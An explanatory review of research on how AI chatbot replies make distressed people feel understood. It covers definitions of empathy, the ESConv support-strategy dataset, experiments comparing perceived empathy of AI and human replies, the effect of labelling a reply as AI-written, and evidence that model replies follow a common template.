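# How AI replies make distressed people feel understood: empathy, specific reflection and follow-up questions

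## Emotional support, empathy and feeling understood: the basic ideas

Emotional support means helping someone in distress, mainly through conversation. The supporter listens, shows some understanding of what happened, comforts the other person, and perhaps helps them think about what to do next. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) distinguishes emotional support from informational support (facts and advice) and tangible support, such as bringing food to a sick friend. An emotional-support dialogue is a conversation whose main purpose is to ease distress.

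Many people now seek emotional support from large language models, the AI systems behind products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents had used AI for socioemotional support or mental health advice. Readers often rate the models' replies as more empathic than replies by people, including trained crisis responders. It is much less clear what in a reply makes the person who wrote the message feel understood, and part of the difficulty is vocabulary.

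Computer scientists have a working definition of the task. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, start from a person with a problem and a negative emotion of some intensity, from 1 to 5. The supporter knows none of this at the outset. They have to find out what is wrong, comfort the person and offer ways to cope, and the conversation counts as effective if the intensity is lower at the end. This is a definition in terms of relief, and relief can come apart from feeling understood. Suppose a user (the person in distress who writes to the AI) sends this message:

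"I had my dad's dog put down this morning. He died in March and she was the last thing of his I had. Everyone says she had a good life."

A reply could make this user feel thoroughly understood and leave them exactly as sad as before.

### Four things that "empathy" can name

*Empathy* (2016), a review of the concept, examined 43 distinct definitions. Mark Davis, a psychologist who has tried to sort them out, told the Association for Psychological Science that "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." For written replies to a distressed person, four senses matter most:

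- Sharing a feeling: someone reads the message about the dog and becomes sad too. Davis and his coauthors call this vicarious affect.
- Grasping a feeling: someone works out what the morning was like for this user, for whom the dog was also what remained of a father. Davis's term is perspective taking. Carl Rogers, the founder of person-centred therapy, had something close to this in mind in 1957 when he wrote of sensing a client's private world "as if" it were one's own, without losing the "as if".
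- Expressing that grasp: someone puts it into words that the user can read.
- Being perceived to have it: the user, or an onlooker, takes those words as a sign of understanding.

People also use "empathy" to mean compassion, the wish that the other person suffer less. Compassion is a motive, and someone can have it while understanding the other person very little.

Three of the four senses come roughly in sequence. Barrett-Lennard's *The empathy cycle* describes a process in which one person inwardly resonates with another and tries to convey that understanding, which the other person then takes in or doesn't. Barrett-Lennard's *The phases and focus of empathy* calls these phases semi-autonomous. Because they are partly independent, measures taken at different phases should agree only moderately at best.

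In the dog message, "everyone" may well be sad for the user and understand perfectly well what the dog meant, but saying that the dog had a good life doesn't express either. The reverse, where people feel understood without any empathy behind the reply, has happened since the earliest chatbots. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a person-centred therapist, matched patterns in what people typed and rephrased their own words back to them. It had no feelings and no real grasp of anyone's situation, yet Smith and colleagues recount that people felt it truly understood them and asked for time alone with it.

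So a high empathy score for an AI reply is evidence about the empathy the reply expresses and the empathy people perceive in it. It doesn't establish whether the model understands anything, and it isn't evidence that the model shares the feeling. Perceived empathy is how empathic a reply seems to whoever rates it, and in many studies the rater is a stranger reading someone else's message. The user may judge the same reply differently, since only the user knows the experience it was supposed to fit.

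### Feeling heard

Research on close relationships offers a well-developed theory of how a person comes to feel understood. In 1988 the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed an account of how intimacy arises in a single exchange. *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) sets out the steps. One person discloses something personal, the other responds in words or behaviour, and the first person interprets the response. They feel closer to the extent that it seems understanding, validating and caring. An understanding response accurately captures their needs, feelings and situation, a validating one confirms that they are accepted and valued as an individual, and a caring one shows affection and concern. Psychologists call this judgement perceived responsiveness. Reis and Shaver gave it more weight than either the disclosure or the actual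 response, so a sincere and skilful response can fail if the other person does not perceive these qualities in it.

Laurenceau and colleagues tested the account with diaries. In their first study, 69 students filled in a form soon after each one-to-one interaction for a week, rating 1,494 interactions in total. Intimacy was higher when students said that they and their partner had disclosed more, and feeling accepted by the partner accounted for part of the link. In a second study, which ran for two weeks and used broader measures, disclosing emotions predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts. The evidence fits the theory, but each student supplied all the ratings of their own interactions, so a good mood could have raised them all. These were also everyday encounters, and presumably few were about anything like a death.

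Feeling heard is closely related to perceived responsiveness but concerns a single conversation. In *Feeling heard*, Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023) reviewed several literatures and identified five components: having a voice, receiving attention, empathy, respect, and common ground, the feeling that "we understand each other". Surveys of 194 Dutch and 1,000 American adults suggested that people experience the five as one thing, which an eight-item questionnaire can measure. The shorter definition in *AI can help people feel heard* suits exchanges with a machine better: feeling heard is perceiving that one is understood, validated and valued. "Feeling understood" has the same meaning below.

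Common ground is the hardest component to establish in a single reply. Roos and colleagues say two people build it in three steps: the speaker says something, the listener shows how they understood it, and the speaker confirms or corrects that understanding. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) report in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* that conversation analysts find the same pattern in psychotherapy. On this view, a supporter can say what they understood, but the other person decides whether it is right.

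Smith and colleagues argue that the intimacy account should apply to chatbots wherever people disclose personal things to them and perceive the answers as understanding, validating and caring, and that for at least some people both happen. Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, tested this experimentally. In their second study, with 158 participants, deeper conversation topics led people to disclose more. Those who disclosed more saw the chatbot as more responsive, and those who saw it as more responsive felt closer to it. The researchers set the depth of the topics and the style of the replies but only measured disclosure and responsiveness, so the evidence for the middle steps is correlational. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, the background instructions for the warm style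 made the chatbot warm, empathetic and human-like all at once, so the result cannot be traced to any one of these qualities.

### The moves a supporter can make

Most of the lists that AI researchers use to break supportive replies into their parts derive from counselling. Rogers and his followers emphasised showing clients that the therapist had understood them, and his successors turned this into teachable skills. The psychologist Clara Hill arranged such skills in three stages: exploring the problem, gaining insight into it, and taking action.

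Liu and colleagues adapted Hill's scheme for chatbots. They replaced insight with "comforting", because reinterpreting someone's feelings and behaviour is difficult and risky for a supporter without experience. For similar reasons they left out a skill called challenging, in which the helper points out discrepancies or irrational beliefs. This left seven strategies and a catch-all category. To build a dataset called ESConv, they then paid crowdworkers to hold supportive conversations by text and label each message with the strategy behind it.

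| Strategy in ESConv | What the supporter does | Share of supporter messages |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks for information that helps the person spell out the problem, preferably with open questions | 20.9% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Points to the person's strengths, encourages, reassures | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes something to do, without dictating | 15.6% |
| Self-disclosure | Tells of a similar experience or a shared emotion | 9.4% |
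| Reflection of feelings | Puts the person's feelings into words | 7.8% |
| Information | Gives facts, opinions or resources, or answers questions | 6.1% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Rephrases what the person said, more concisely | 5.9% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, and anything else | 18.1% |

ESConv has no separate label for validation, which means telling the user that the feeling makes sense or is normal, so validating remarks end up under different labels. In one conversation that Liu and colleagues print, a student is upset that their school has closed. The supporter's remark that this is really upsetting and stressful is labelled as affirmation, while "I can see how that would make you frustrated" is labelled as restatement. ESConv also has no label for the minimal response, a very short reply such as "I see" that lets the user go on. A count of ESConv labels is therefore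 a poor guide to how much validating or quiet listening took place.

Of the 5,449 people who applied to be supporters for the dataset, 425 passed the training. Help-seekers rated the supporters' messages during the conversations, three quarters of which were about something the help-seeker was going through at the time. The researchers kept 1,053 of the 2,472 conversations, and those they kept averaged about 30 messages and 23 minutes. Supporters tended to ask questions early and make suggestions late, and they offered reassurance fairly evenly throughout.

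Average emotional intensity fell from 4.04 before the conversation to 2.14 after it. Liu and colleagues say this shows that the support worked, which seems too strong, because a drop in intensity was one of the criteria for keeping a conversation and there was no comparison group. Conversations also had to meet a minimum average message length, which would tend to exclude supporters who said little.

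ESConv remains a standard resource five years on, in a version with 1,300 dialogues. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) uses its strategies as the common inventory for comparing real and synthetic counselling, but warns that the supporters were trained peers, not professionals. The difference is clearest in self-disclosure, which peers do often and professional norms discourage. If a language model said "I lost my dog last year too", it would also be false. Giving each turn a single strategy label is also a simplification. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) found two or more strategies in 17.7% of supporters' turns.

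### How a chat model learns to reply

A chat model first learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. Its developers then train it on examples of good replies so that it produces similar ones. Next, the model writes its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This score is called the reward. Zhu and colleagues used both examples and rewards with ESConv. They first trained a model on the human supporters' messages, then rewarded it mainly for choosing the same strategies in the same order as the human had. The reward did not measure whether anyone felt heard. Exact matches rose from about 30% to 34%.

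### One message, four replies

Here are four replies that the user with the dog might receive.

- Reply A: "I'm so sorry for your loss. Losing someone you love is incredibly hard, and whatever you're feeling right now is valid. Be gentle with yourself."
- Reply B: "This may feel like losing him again, and 'a good life' doesn't touch that."
- Reply C is Reply B with an open question added: "What was she like with your dad?"
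- Reply D is Reply A with five coping tips added: keep to a routine, talk to someone you trust, make an album of photos, write her a letter, look for a pet-loss support group.

Reply A consists of sympathy and validation, and it would work just as well for someone whose grandmother had died. Specificity is how much a reply depends on what the particular user said. Reply A has low specificity, which also makes it hard to get wrong.

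Reply B depends on the detail about the father, and its second half answers the user's last sentence. The user's message contains no feeling words, so the idea of a second loss is an inference. This makes Reply B what counsellors call a complex reflection (a simple one would only restate that the dog was the last thing of the father's). The inference could be wrong. This morning the user may mostly feel guilt about the decision, or relief that a sick animal is no longer in pain. Reply B also sides with the user against the people who offered comfort, which assumes that the user found the comfort empty.

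The question in Reply C is a follow-up question, which picks up something the user said and invites them to say more about it. It gives the user an easy way to correct the guess, but answering takes effort on a day when they may not want to talk. The tips in Reply D belong to Hill's action stage. They make the reply several times longer and offer advice the user has not asked for, at least not openly.

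Some pairs allow clearer comparisons than others. B and C differ only in the question and the length, and A and D only in the tips and the length. A and B differ in several ways. B drops the condolence, adds the detail, makes the guess and disagrees with the user's friends. If readers preferred one of those two, it would be hard to know which difference was the reason.

Scoring schemes also differ in how they separate these elements. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and AI replies to ESConv dialogues, has separate scores for acknowledging and validating feelings, which Reply A does, and for tracking the specific details of the conversation, which Reply B does. It also scores how helpfully a reply moves the conversation forward. A relevant follow-up question and a concrete next step both count towards that score, so Reply C and Reply D could score the same on it.

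## Whether people feel heard by an AI, and what changes when they know it is one

Most of the evidence comes from single written replies. Someone describes a difficult situation, a person and a language model each write a reply, and raters score the replies. In some studies the raters are recipients, who wrote the message being answered. In others they are bystanders, who read a stranger's message, so their scores measure only perceived empathy. Researchers also vary what raters believe about who wrote the reply.

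### Ratings by recipients

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked participants to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with. Each participant later read one reply, from either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers mislabelled some replies, so that some participants believed a human had written the chatbot's reply, and others the reverse. Participants then rated how heard and understood they felt, how accurate the reply was and how connected they felt to whoever wrote it.

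Leaving the label aside, Bing Chat's replies did better than the human ones on all of these measures. Recipients also reported more hope and less distress after reading Bing Chat's replies, according to a press release from the researchers' university, USC (2024). The comparison was with ordinary strangers who had no training in emotional support.

Chatbots tend to write more than people do, and *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer replies get higher compassion ratings. Length is a weaker explanation for this result, though, because Yin and colleagues matched the chatbot's replies to the median length of the human ones, according to *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a set of Korean course notes on the experiment. The result may instead be partly because models have a reliable template for sympathy, as the title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) suggests. The psychologist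 Mark Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that a model's reply resembles an average of many people's attempts at comfort, with the individual mistakes removed.

### Ratings by bystanders

Bystander studies are more common and usually show a larger advantage for the AI. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, used ten short first-person accounts, half of them about happy events. They collected replies from GPT-4, members of the public chosen for writing compassionately, and volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Across four experiments, 556 bystanders compared the replies in pairs. When they did not know who had written each reply, they rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher than the crisis responders' on a five-point compassion scale and preferred them 74% of the time. The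 gap was wider for the unhappy accounts.

This does not show that GPT-4 would be better at crisis work. The volunteers had trained to support people by telephone, where they can hear the caller and ask for clarification. Only five of them wrote replies, and bystanders found their replies no more compassionate than those from selected members of the public.

The largest group of comparisons comes from health care. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies, and 13 found significantly higher empathy ratings for AI than for human professionals. The other two were in dermatology. Pooling the 13 studies with usable data gave a standardised difference of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which they equate to roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

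The effect is large, but the studies behind it are weak. Fourteen of the 15 measured empathy with unvalidated tools, often a single question, and the reviewers judged six to be at serious risk of bias. Four took their human answers from Reddit, where doctors reply to strangers for free and probably in a hurry. In a study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher on empathy than the human ones, but its brief answers did not differ significantly.

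None of these ratings came from the person who had asked the question, although some of the raters were patients. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a study in which 64 patients rated ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians 2.70. Howcroft and colleagues class those patients as proxies because they were judging answers to other people's questions.

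*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a study of emotional support. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama questions that people had posted to a public counselling site and that licensed therapists had answered there. The answers were rated by 150 members of the public and 23 other therapists, and the researchers did not mention AI until the rating was over. Both groups found the models' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive than the therapists'.

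### The label effect

The label effect is the drop in perceived empathy or feeling heard when people believe a reply came from an AI. The cleanest test holds the text constant. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants all received an AI's reply to their own emotional situation. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* reports that participants in the first study waited a minute while the AI, or supposedly another participant, wrote the reply. People who believed a human had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and it left them with more positive and fewer negative emotions.

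According to the abstract of the preprint *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, even people who were told that a human wrote the reply gave lower ratings if they suspected that the writer had used AI. The effect appeared with different models, reply lengths and waiting times, and it came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them.

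The replies to the user whose father's dog had died suggest why. "I'm so sorry for your loss", in Reply A, expresses the writer's feeling, so it matters whether the writer has feelings. "This may feel like losing him again", in Reply B, is about the user, who can compare it with their own experience whoever wrote it. If this explanation is right, a specific reflection should lose less of its effect than general sympathy does when people are told that an AI wrote it. This is a conjecture, because Rubin and colleagues' finding concerns what the replies emphasised, not how specific they were.

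Bystanders may be less sensitive to the label. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a breakup. People wrote half of them and GPT-4 wrote the other half, and the researchers chose the ones that sounded most human. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label made no significant difference. But the researchers excluded nearly a third of the original sample for failing to recall their instructions, so many people may have barely noticed the label.

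The second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page and added an icon. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5, and agreement that the author seemed to share the friend's emotions from 3.41 to 3.08. It had no significant effect on whether the author seemed to detect the friend's emotions or to be motivated to engage with them.

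Festor and colleagues conclude that there is little bias against AI, which may be a bit strong. They counted results as significant only if p was below 0.01, and the two null results in the second experiment had p-values of 0.04 and 0.012. In the first experiment, every average they report was lower with the AI label than with the human one. Still, the label's effects were smaller than the differences between GPT-4's advice and the human advice on most measures. It also makes sense that people judging advice to someone else would care less about who or what wrote it.

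### How the two effects can cancel

Outside the laboratory, people usually know whether they are writing to a chatbot. The comparison that matters to them is between a human reply labelled as human and an AI reply labelled as AI. In that comparison the AI reply gains whatever its wording is worth and loses whatever the label costs. The averages for overall quality in Festor and colleagues' first experiment show the arithmetic:

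| Who wrote the advice | Label | Average quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 3.64 |
| AI | Human | 4.13 |
| AI | AI | 3.91 |

The wording adds 0.49 and the label takes away 0.22, which leaves the AI 0.27 ahead. The label difference was not significant in this experiment, so these figures only illustrate how the two effects combine. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, where recipients rated replies to their own stories, the two effects "essentially cancel each other out", as Wakslak said in USC's press release, and recipients felt equally heard by either source when the labels were accurate. Among the bystanders in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study, labels reduced GPT-4's lead over the crisis responders from 0.83 to 0.38 points.

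So whether the effects cancel depends on how good the human writers are and how much the readers mind AI. Some of Yin and colleagues' recipients felt uneasy when they learned that a machine had written an empathic response, while people who viewed AI more favourably penalised it less. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) points out that the two findings are compatible because one is about how people judge the response and the other is about how they judge its source.

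### Choosing a human anyway

In most of these experiments the researchers decided who would reply, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose. In three of their four studies, people imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and then read a reply that actually came from that source. In the fourth study, they described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and came back later to read replies to at most two of them. The AI was GPT-4o, except in the third study, which reused the GPT-4 and human replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments.

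| Study | Situations | Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (152 adults) | Imagined | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall reply quality) |
| 2 (196 students) | Imagined | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 (feeling heard) |
| 3 (195 students) | Imagined | Crisis responders and selected members of the public | 62.1% | 0.21 (feeling heard) |
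| 4 (148 adults) | Their own | Members of the public | 58.4% | 0.26 (feeling heard) |

People chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher, which Wenger and colleagues call the AI empathy choice paradox. The preference for humans is fairly mild. In the fourth study, 48% of participants chose the human most of the time, 26% chose the AI most of the time, and the rest split their choices evenly. The AI's lead in ratings shrinks a lot when the human replies are better or when people ask about their own lives.

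The ratings warrant caution for two reasons. First, participants rated only replies from the source they had just picked, so people who never chose the AI never rated it, and those who did choose it may have wanted what it offers. The comparison therefore lacks the random assignment of Yin and colleagues' experiment. Second, the "feeling heard" score averaged three items, about feeling comforted, cared for and validated, but none about feeling understood. AI replies also had no reliable advantage over high-quality human ones in how authentic they felt or how connected people felt to the writer.

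People choose a source before they have read a reply, and they may want things from a human that a well-written reply does not supply, which could help explain the paradox. Other studies find the same preference. Festor and colleagues report that Rubin's participants would wait significantly longer for a human's reply when they could have had an AI's at once. In Wang and colleagues' study, 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist than a language model if they needed support. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review of this research by the psychologist Desmond Ong and three colleagues, describes the overall picture as "two dueling effects and a paradox".

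The humans offering empathy in Wenger's experiments were all strangers. In Penn State's *Why do people prefer human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher?* (2026), Cameron says people might accept clumsier empathy from a close friend because of the connection, but calls this an open question. Wenger adds that AI may be most valuable when nobody else is available. The experiments didn't test that situation, because participants had to choose between a human deck and an AI deck.

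### Low expectations, less fear of judgement

Knowing that they are talking to a chatbot can also help people. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) first asked 199 people what they expected of humans and of AI systems. On a seven-point scale, participants rated humans' capacity for empathy at 6.41 and AI's at 2.69. They also thought AI much less capable of judging people negatively (3.76, against 6.20 for humans). Raveendhran and Foulk argue that both beliefs work in AI's favour.

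Their first two studies tested whether people worry less about being judged by an AI. Participants imagined that a supervisor had been rude to them, wrote about it, and then all heard the same recorded message of support. In the first study, those who thought the message came from an AI worried less about what the supporter thought of them than those who thought it came from a coworker (3.00 against 3.45 out of 5). They also reported less anxiety and stress. The second study found the same when the supposed human was a stranger on a support hotline. The AI label can therefore make people feel safer even while it makes them feel less heard, and a person who is ashamed of something might reasonably care more about feeling safe.

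The benefit was weaker in a real exchange. In the third study, participants described an unpleasant encounter of their own and got one reply, from either GPT-3.5 or another participant. They feared judgement less with the AI, but their anxiety, stress and negative mood were no lower overall.

The remaining three studies used live conversations with several turns, which are rare in this literature. In two of them, everyone talked to GPT-4o, but half believed they were talking to a trained hotline worker. People who knew it was an AI rated its empathy higher relative to their expectations (71.9 against 65.5 in the first study, on a 100-point scale where 50 meant "as expected"). This is compatible with the label effect, because someone who expects very little from a chatbot can be pleasantly surprised by a decent reply and still find it less empathic than the same words from a person.

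In Raveendhran and Foulk's last study, the human partners were real. The researchers found evidence that AI support seemed more effective because it exceeded people's expectations, but perceived effectiveness did not differ significantly between the AI and the humans (p = 0.25). This is roughly what we would expect from Yin and colleagues' results when sources are accurately labelled. However, the study did not measure feeling heard, and it dealt with problems like rudeness in a restaurant or a quarrel with a coworker.

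Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe earlier research in which people talked about their emotions for 25 minutes and benefited equally whether they thought their partner was a person or a chatbot. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, found that people's impressions of a chatbot they know is one still depend a good deal on how it presents itself. Their chatbot displayed either a short "thinking" message before it answered or nothing. A message about wanting the user to feel safe and validated made the chatbot seem warmer and more empathic, although the researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice that followed in every condition. When it displayed no message, participants described it as less warm and as making little effort.

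Even the 2026 papers that compare AI with human supporters used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the older papers used models of the same generations. Today's models may write better replies, which would increase the first effect. The label effect depends on attitudes and expectations, which could change in either direction as people get used to chatbots. Raveendhran and Foulk say that people may expect more of AI as they gain experience with it, which could reduce the advantage it gets from low expectations.

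### Can something that doesn't feel understand anyone?

Some critics think that the ratings miss the point. The philosopher Carlos Montemayor and colleagues argued in 2022 that there are obstacles in principle to an empathic AI, chiefly that it cannot experience emotions. The psychologist Anat Perry argued in 2023 that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy, in part because human empathy takes effort and the effort tells the recipient that they matter. Put together, their case runs roughly as follows:

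1. A distressed person who wants to be understood wants someone to take in what the experience is like and to care about it.
2. Taking in what an experience is like requires the capacity to feel.
3. Caring requires that the person matters to the one who cares, and effort is how people show this.
4. A language model feels nothing and makes no emotional effort.
5. So a language model cannot understand anyone in this sense, and people who feel understood by one are mistaken.

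Both sides generally accept the fourth premise, but the second is more doubtful. Sharing a feeling requires having feelings, by definition, but working out what someone feels may not. A model that writes "This may feel like losing him again" has made the same inference that a perceptive friend might. A defender of the premise can answer that the friend knows what loss is, while the model only has the words. Whether the model's inference counts as understanding then depends partly on what one means by the term. Festor and colleagues' raters made a similar distinction when they scored GPT-4's advice higher for detecting the friend's emotional state but no higher for sharing it.

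Perry's point about effort has some support. In Wenger and colleagues' studies, people who thought more effort had gone into a reply also felt more heard, and in two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for human replies. But participants consistently thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or they may have inferred effort from careful writing. So people sometimes credit a machine with effort, but this does not contradict Perry's claim about value, because the effort they perceived did not exist.

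A woman might receive a letter about her late father from one of his old colleagues. One line says that he made jokes when he was shy, and she cries because it is exactly right. A month later she learns that the colleague typed a few facts into a chatbot and signed the result. She has lost something real, because she had believed that the colleague sat down one evening and thought about her father, and he hadn't. But the line about the jokes is still true, and she may still feel that it captured him.

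The case mixes two complaints, because the colleague also deceived her. Suppose instead that she had told a chatbot about her father and received the same line, knowing where it came from. Then nobody has misled her, and she has no belief about the colleague to give up. If the line still moves her, anyone defending the fifth step of the argument needs to explain what she is mistaken about. She would be mistaken if she thought the chatbot grieved with her or cared how she was, but she can feel that the line fits without thinking either of those things.

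Experiments show that people who know they are reading an AI's reply can still feel heard, to about the same degree as with a stranger's reply. Most of these experiments gave different people different labels (AI or human) from the start, so they do not show what happens when a reader finds out later that a reply came from an AI.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), who defend AI empathy in *In praise of empathic AI*, propose asking how its expressions make people feel. On this view, only the response and how people receive it matter. This fits Reis and Shaver's account of intimacy, which gives more weight to how a person perceives a response than to the response itself. The view is well supported as a claim about when people feel heard.

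Feeling heard does not by itself establish that the exchange was valuable. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, argues that the value of empathy depends on more than the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy, for example, is valuable to a child whether or not the child recognises it as genuine. The paper uses this against Perry, since it means that people's dislike of AI empathy doesn't prove it worthless. By the same reasoning, a recipient can also be wrong to welcome empathy. The parent in the example also cares about the child, which critics say a chatbot does not.

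The critics' case is strongest for one part of feeling heard, being valued. A reply can be accurate and tell the user that the feeling makes sense even if no person wrote it, but being valued requires someone who values the user. Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people also builds a relationship, so that someone who needs help later knows whom to turn to. A friend who answers the message about the dog has shown that they might visit next week, but the same words from a chatbot are no evidence that anyone will.

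## Why AI sympathy sounds generic

Generic warmth is sympathy that would fit many other people's messages just as well, like Reply A, the short condolence to the user whose father's dog had died. Sympathy can be more or less generic. Reply D mentions a pet-loss support group, so it fits only people who have lost a pet, but that is still a large group.

Generic sympathy can be sincere. A neighbour who has written "I'm so sorry for your loss" to six families may mean it each time. Accurate details don't prove sincerity, since a fraudster can include them too. Sincere-sounding wording is also easy to produce. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) used software to score the word choice in replies to people facing verbal harassment. Language models' replies scored 46 for "authenticity", compared with 36 for mental health professionals' and 29 for lay people's.

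A sympathetic reply can be short without being generic. "Oh no, not her too" is five words, but it makes sense only as a reply to someone who has already lost somebody. Reply D is much longer and far less specific.

A reply can follow a fixed structure and still be specific. Consider Reply E, a new reply to the same user: "I'm so sorry. She was the last thing you had of your dad's, so of course today hurts twice. Maybe keep a photo of the two of them near you tonight." It expresses sorrow, shows what the writer understood, validates the feeling and gives advice, in an order that models use very often, but it would make sense to almost no one else. Evidence that AI replies share a structure is therefore not by itself evidence that their content is generic, though people tend to confuse the two.

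### Turning replies into strings of letters

The main evidence on structure comes from *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. Emma Gueorguieva, Hongli Zhan and colleagues compared 3,265 AI and 1,290 human replies to Reddit posts asking for support. They sorted what the replies do into ten "tactics", seven of which appear in the template they found. The examples below show how each tactic might look in a reply about the dog.

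| Letter in the template | Tactic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry" |
| V | Validation | "Anyone would be upset" |
| P | Paraphrasing | "It sounds like she was your last link to your dad" |
| E | Empowerment | "You'll get through this" |
| R | Reappraisal | "You spared her a lot of pain" |
| A | Advice | "Keep to a routine" |
| I | Information | "Grief often comes in waves" |
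| None | Assistance | "I'm here if you want to talk" |
| None | Questioning | "What was she like?" |
| None | Self-disclosure | "I lost my dog last year too" |

Paraphrasing here includes guesses about feelings as well as restatements, so it covers both simple and complex reflections. "You've been through a lot" and the line about the father count equally.

Coders marked which phrase in a reply used which tactic and wrote the tactics down in order, as letters. If the same tactic came several times in a row, they wrote its letter once. The researchers then looked for a pattern that would match as many of the strings as possible and cover as much of each string as possible. They wrote it as a regular expression, a notation programmers use to search text. The opening of the template is `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`, which reads as follows:

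- `^` marks the start of the reply.
- `X?` allows one emotional expression, or none.
- `[PV]+` requires at least one paraphrase or validation, and allows any mixture of them.
- `[XE]?` allows one emotional expression or one empowering remark, or neither.
- `[AIP]+` requires at least one piece of advice, information or paraphrasing, and again allows any mixture.

In Reply D, "I'm so sorry for your loss" is an X. The next sentence contains two validations in a row, which become one V. "Be gentle with yourself" and the five tips are all advice, so they become one A. The string is therefore XVA. `X?` matches the X, `[PV]+` matches the V and `[AIP]+` matches the A. `[XE]?` is optional, so the pattern matches the whole reply without it.

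Reply A has the same string, XVA, because one piece of advice counts the same as six. Reply E also matches, though it is far more specific than either. Reply B does not match, because it is a paraphrase followed by at most some validation, which leaves nothing to match `[AIP]+`. The question in Reply C doesn't help it match, since the template has no place for questions.

The pattern also matches some replies that give no advice. Paraphrase (P) appears in both required groups, so a validation followed by a paraphrase is enough for a match.

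The full template continues with a block of validation, emotional expression, empowerment or reappraisal (`[VXER]+`), then another block of advice, information or paraphrasing, and then both blocks once more. A shorter reply also counts if the pattern covers all of it and it stops at the end of one of these stages, as Reply D does.

### How many replies fit

In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered 101 posts. For the human replies, the researchers asked 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field to write as a close friend would. The second study used 1,000 posts, later models from the same three families and, for the human replies, the most upvoted Reddit comment of at least 100 words under each post.

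| Writer | Replies | Match the opening | Match the full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: psychology graduates | 290 | 61% | 40% |
| Study 1: GPT-4 Turbo | 101 | 88% | 83% |
| Study 1: Llama 3.1 | 101 | 92% | 85% |
| Study 1: Qwen2.5 | 101 | 91% | 90% |
| Study 2: Reddit users | 1,000 | 12% | 6% |
| Study 2: GPT-4o | 962 | 72% | 69% |
| Study 2: Llama 3.3 | 1,000 | 88% | 83% |
| Study 2: Qwen3 | 1,000 | 62% | 60% |

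When a model's reply matched the full template, the template covered 81 to 92% of the reply's tactics on average. The models used about as many different tactics per reply as people did (all averaged between 5 and 5.5 in the first study), but they nearly always chose the same few and rarely asked questions. In that study, at least 97% of each model's replies contained a paraphrase and at least 90% contained a validation.

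This is good evidence that the models' replies are much more alike than people's. The size of the gap is less certain, because it depends heavily on which people the models are compared with. The two groups of human writers used quite different tactics (the correlation between them was only 0.37). Reddit users told a story about themselves in 68% of their comments, the psychology graduates in 17% of their replies and the models in the first study in none. The template has no letter for self-disclosure, so a comment that begins "this happened to me too" cannot match it. A good part of the fall from 40% to 6% may just reflect this habit. Many Reddit comments may well follow a template of their own, built around the writer's story.

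The coding adds some noise. For 100 replies from the first study, two coders' strings for the same reply differed by an average of 3.7 edits, in strings about 10.6 letters long. In the second study, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the coding. Its agreement with the human coders averaged 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was 0.59 for validation, one of the template's central parts. Some of the freelancers may also have used AI to write their replies, which would make the true gap in the first study larger than it appears.

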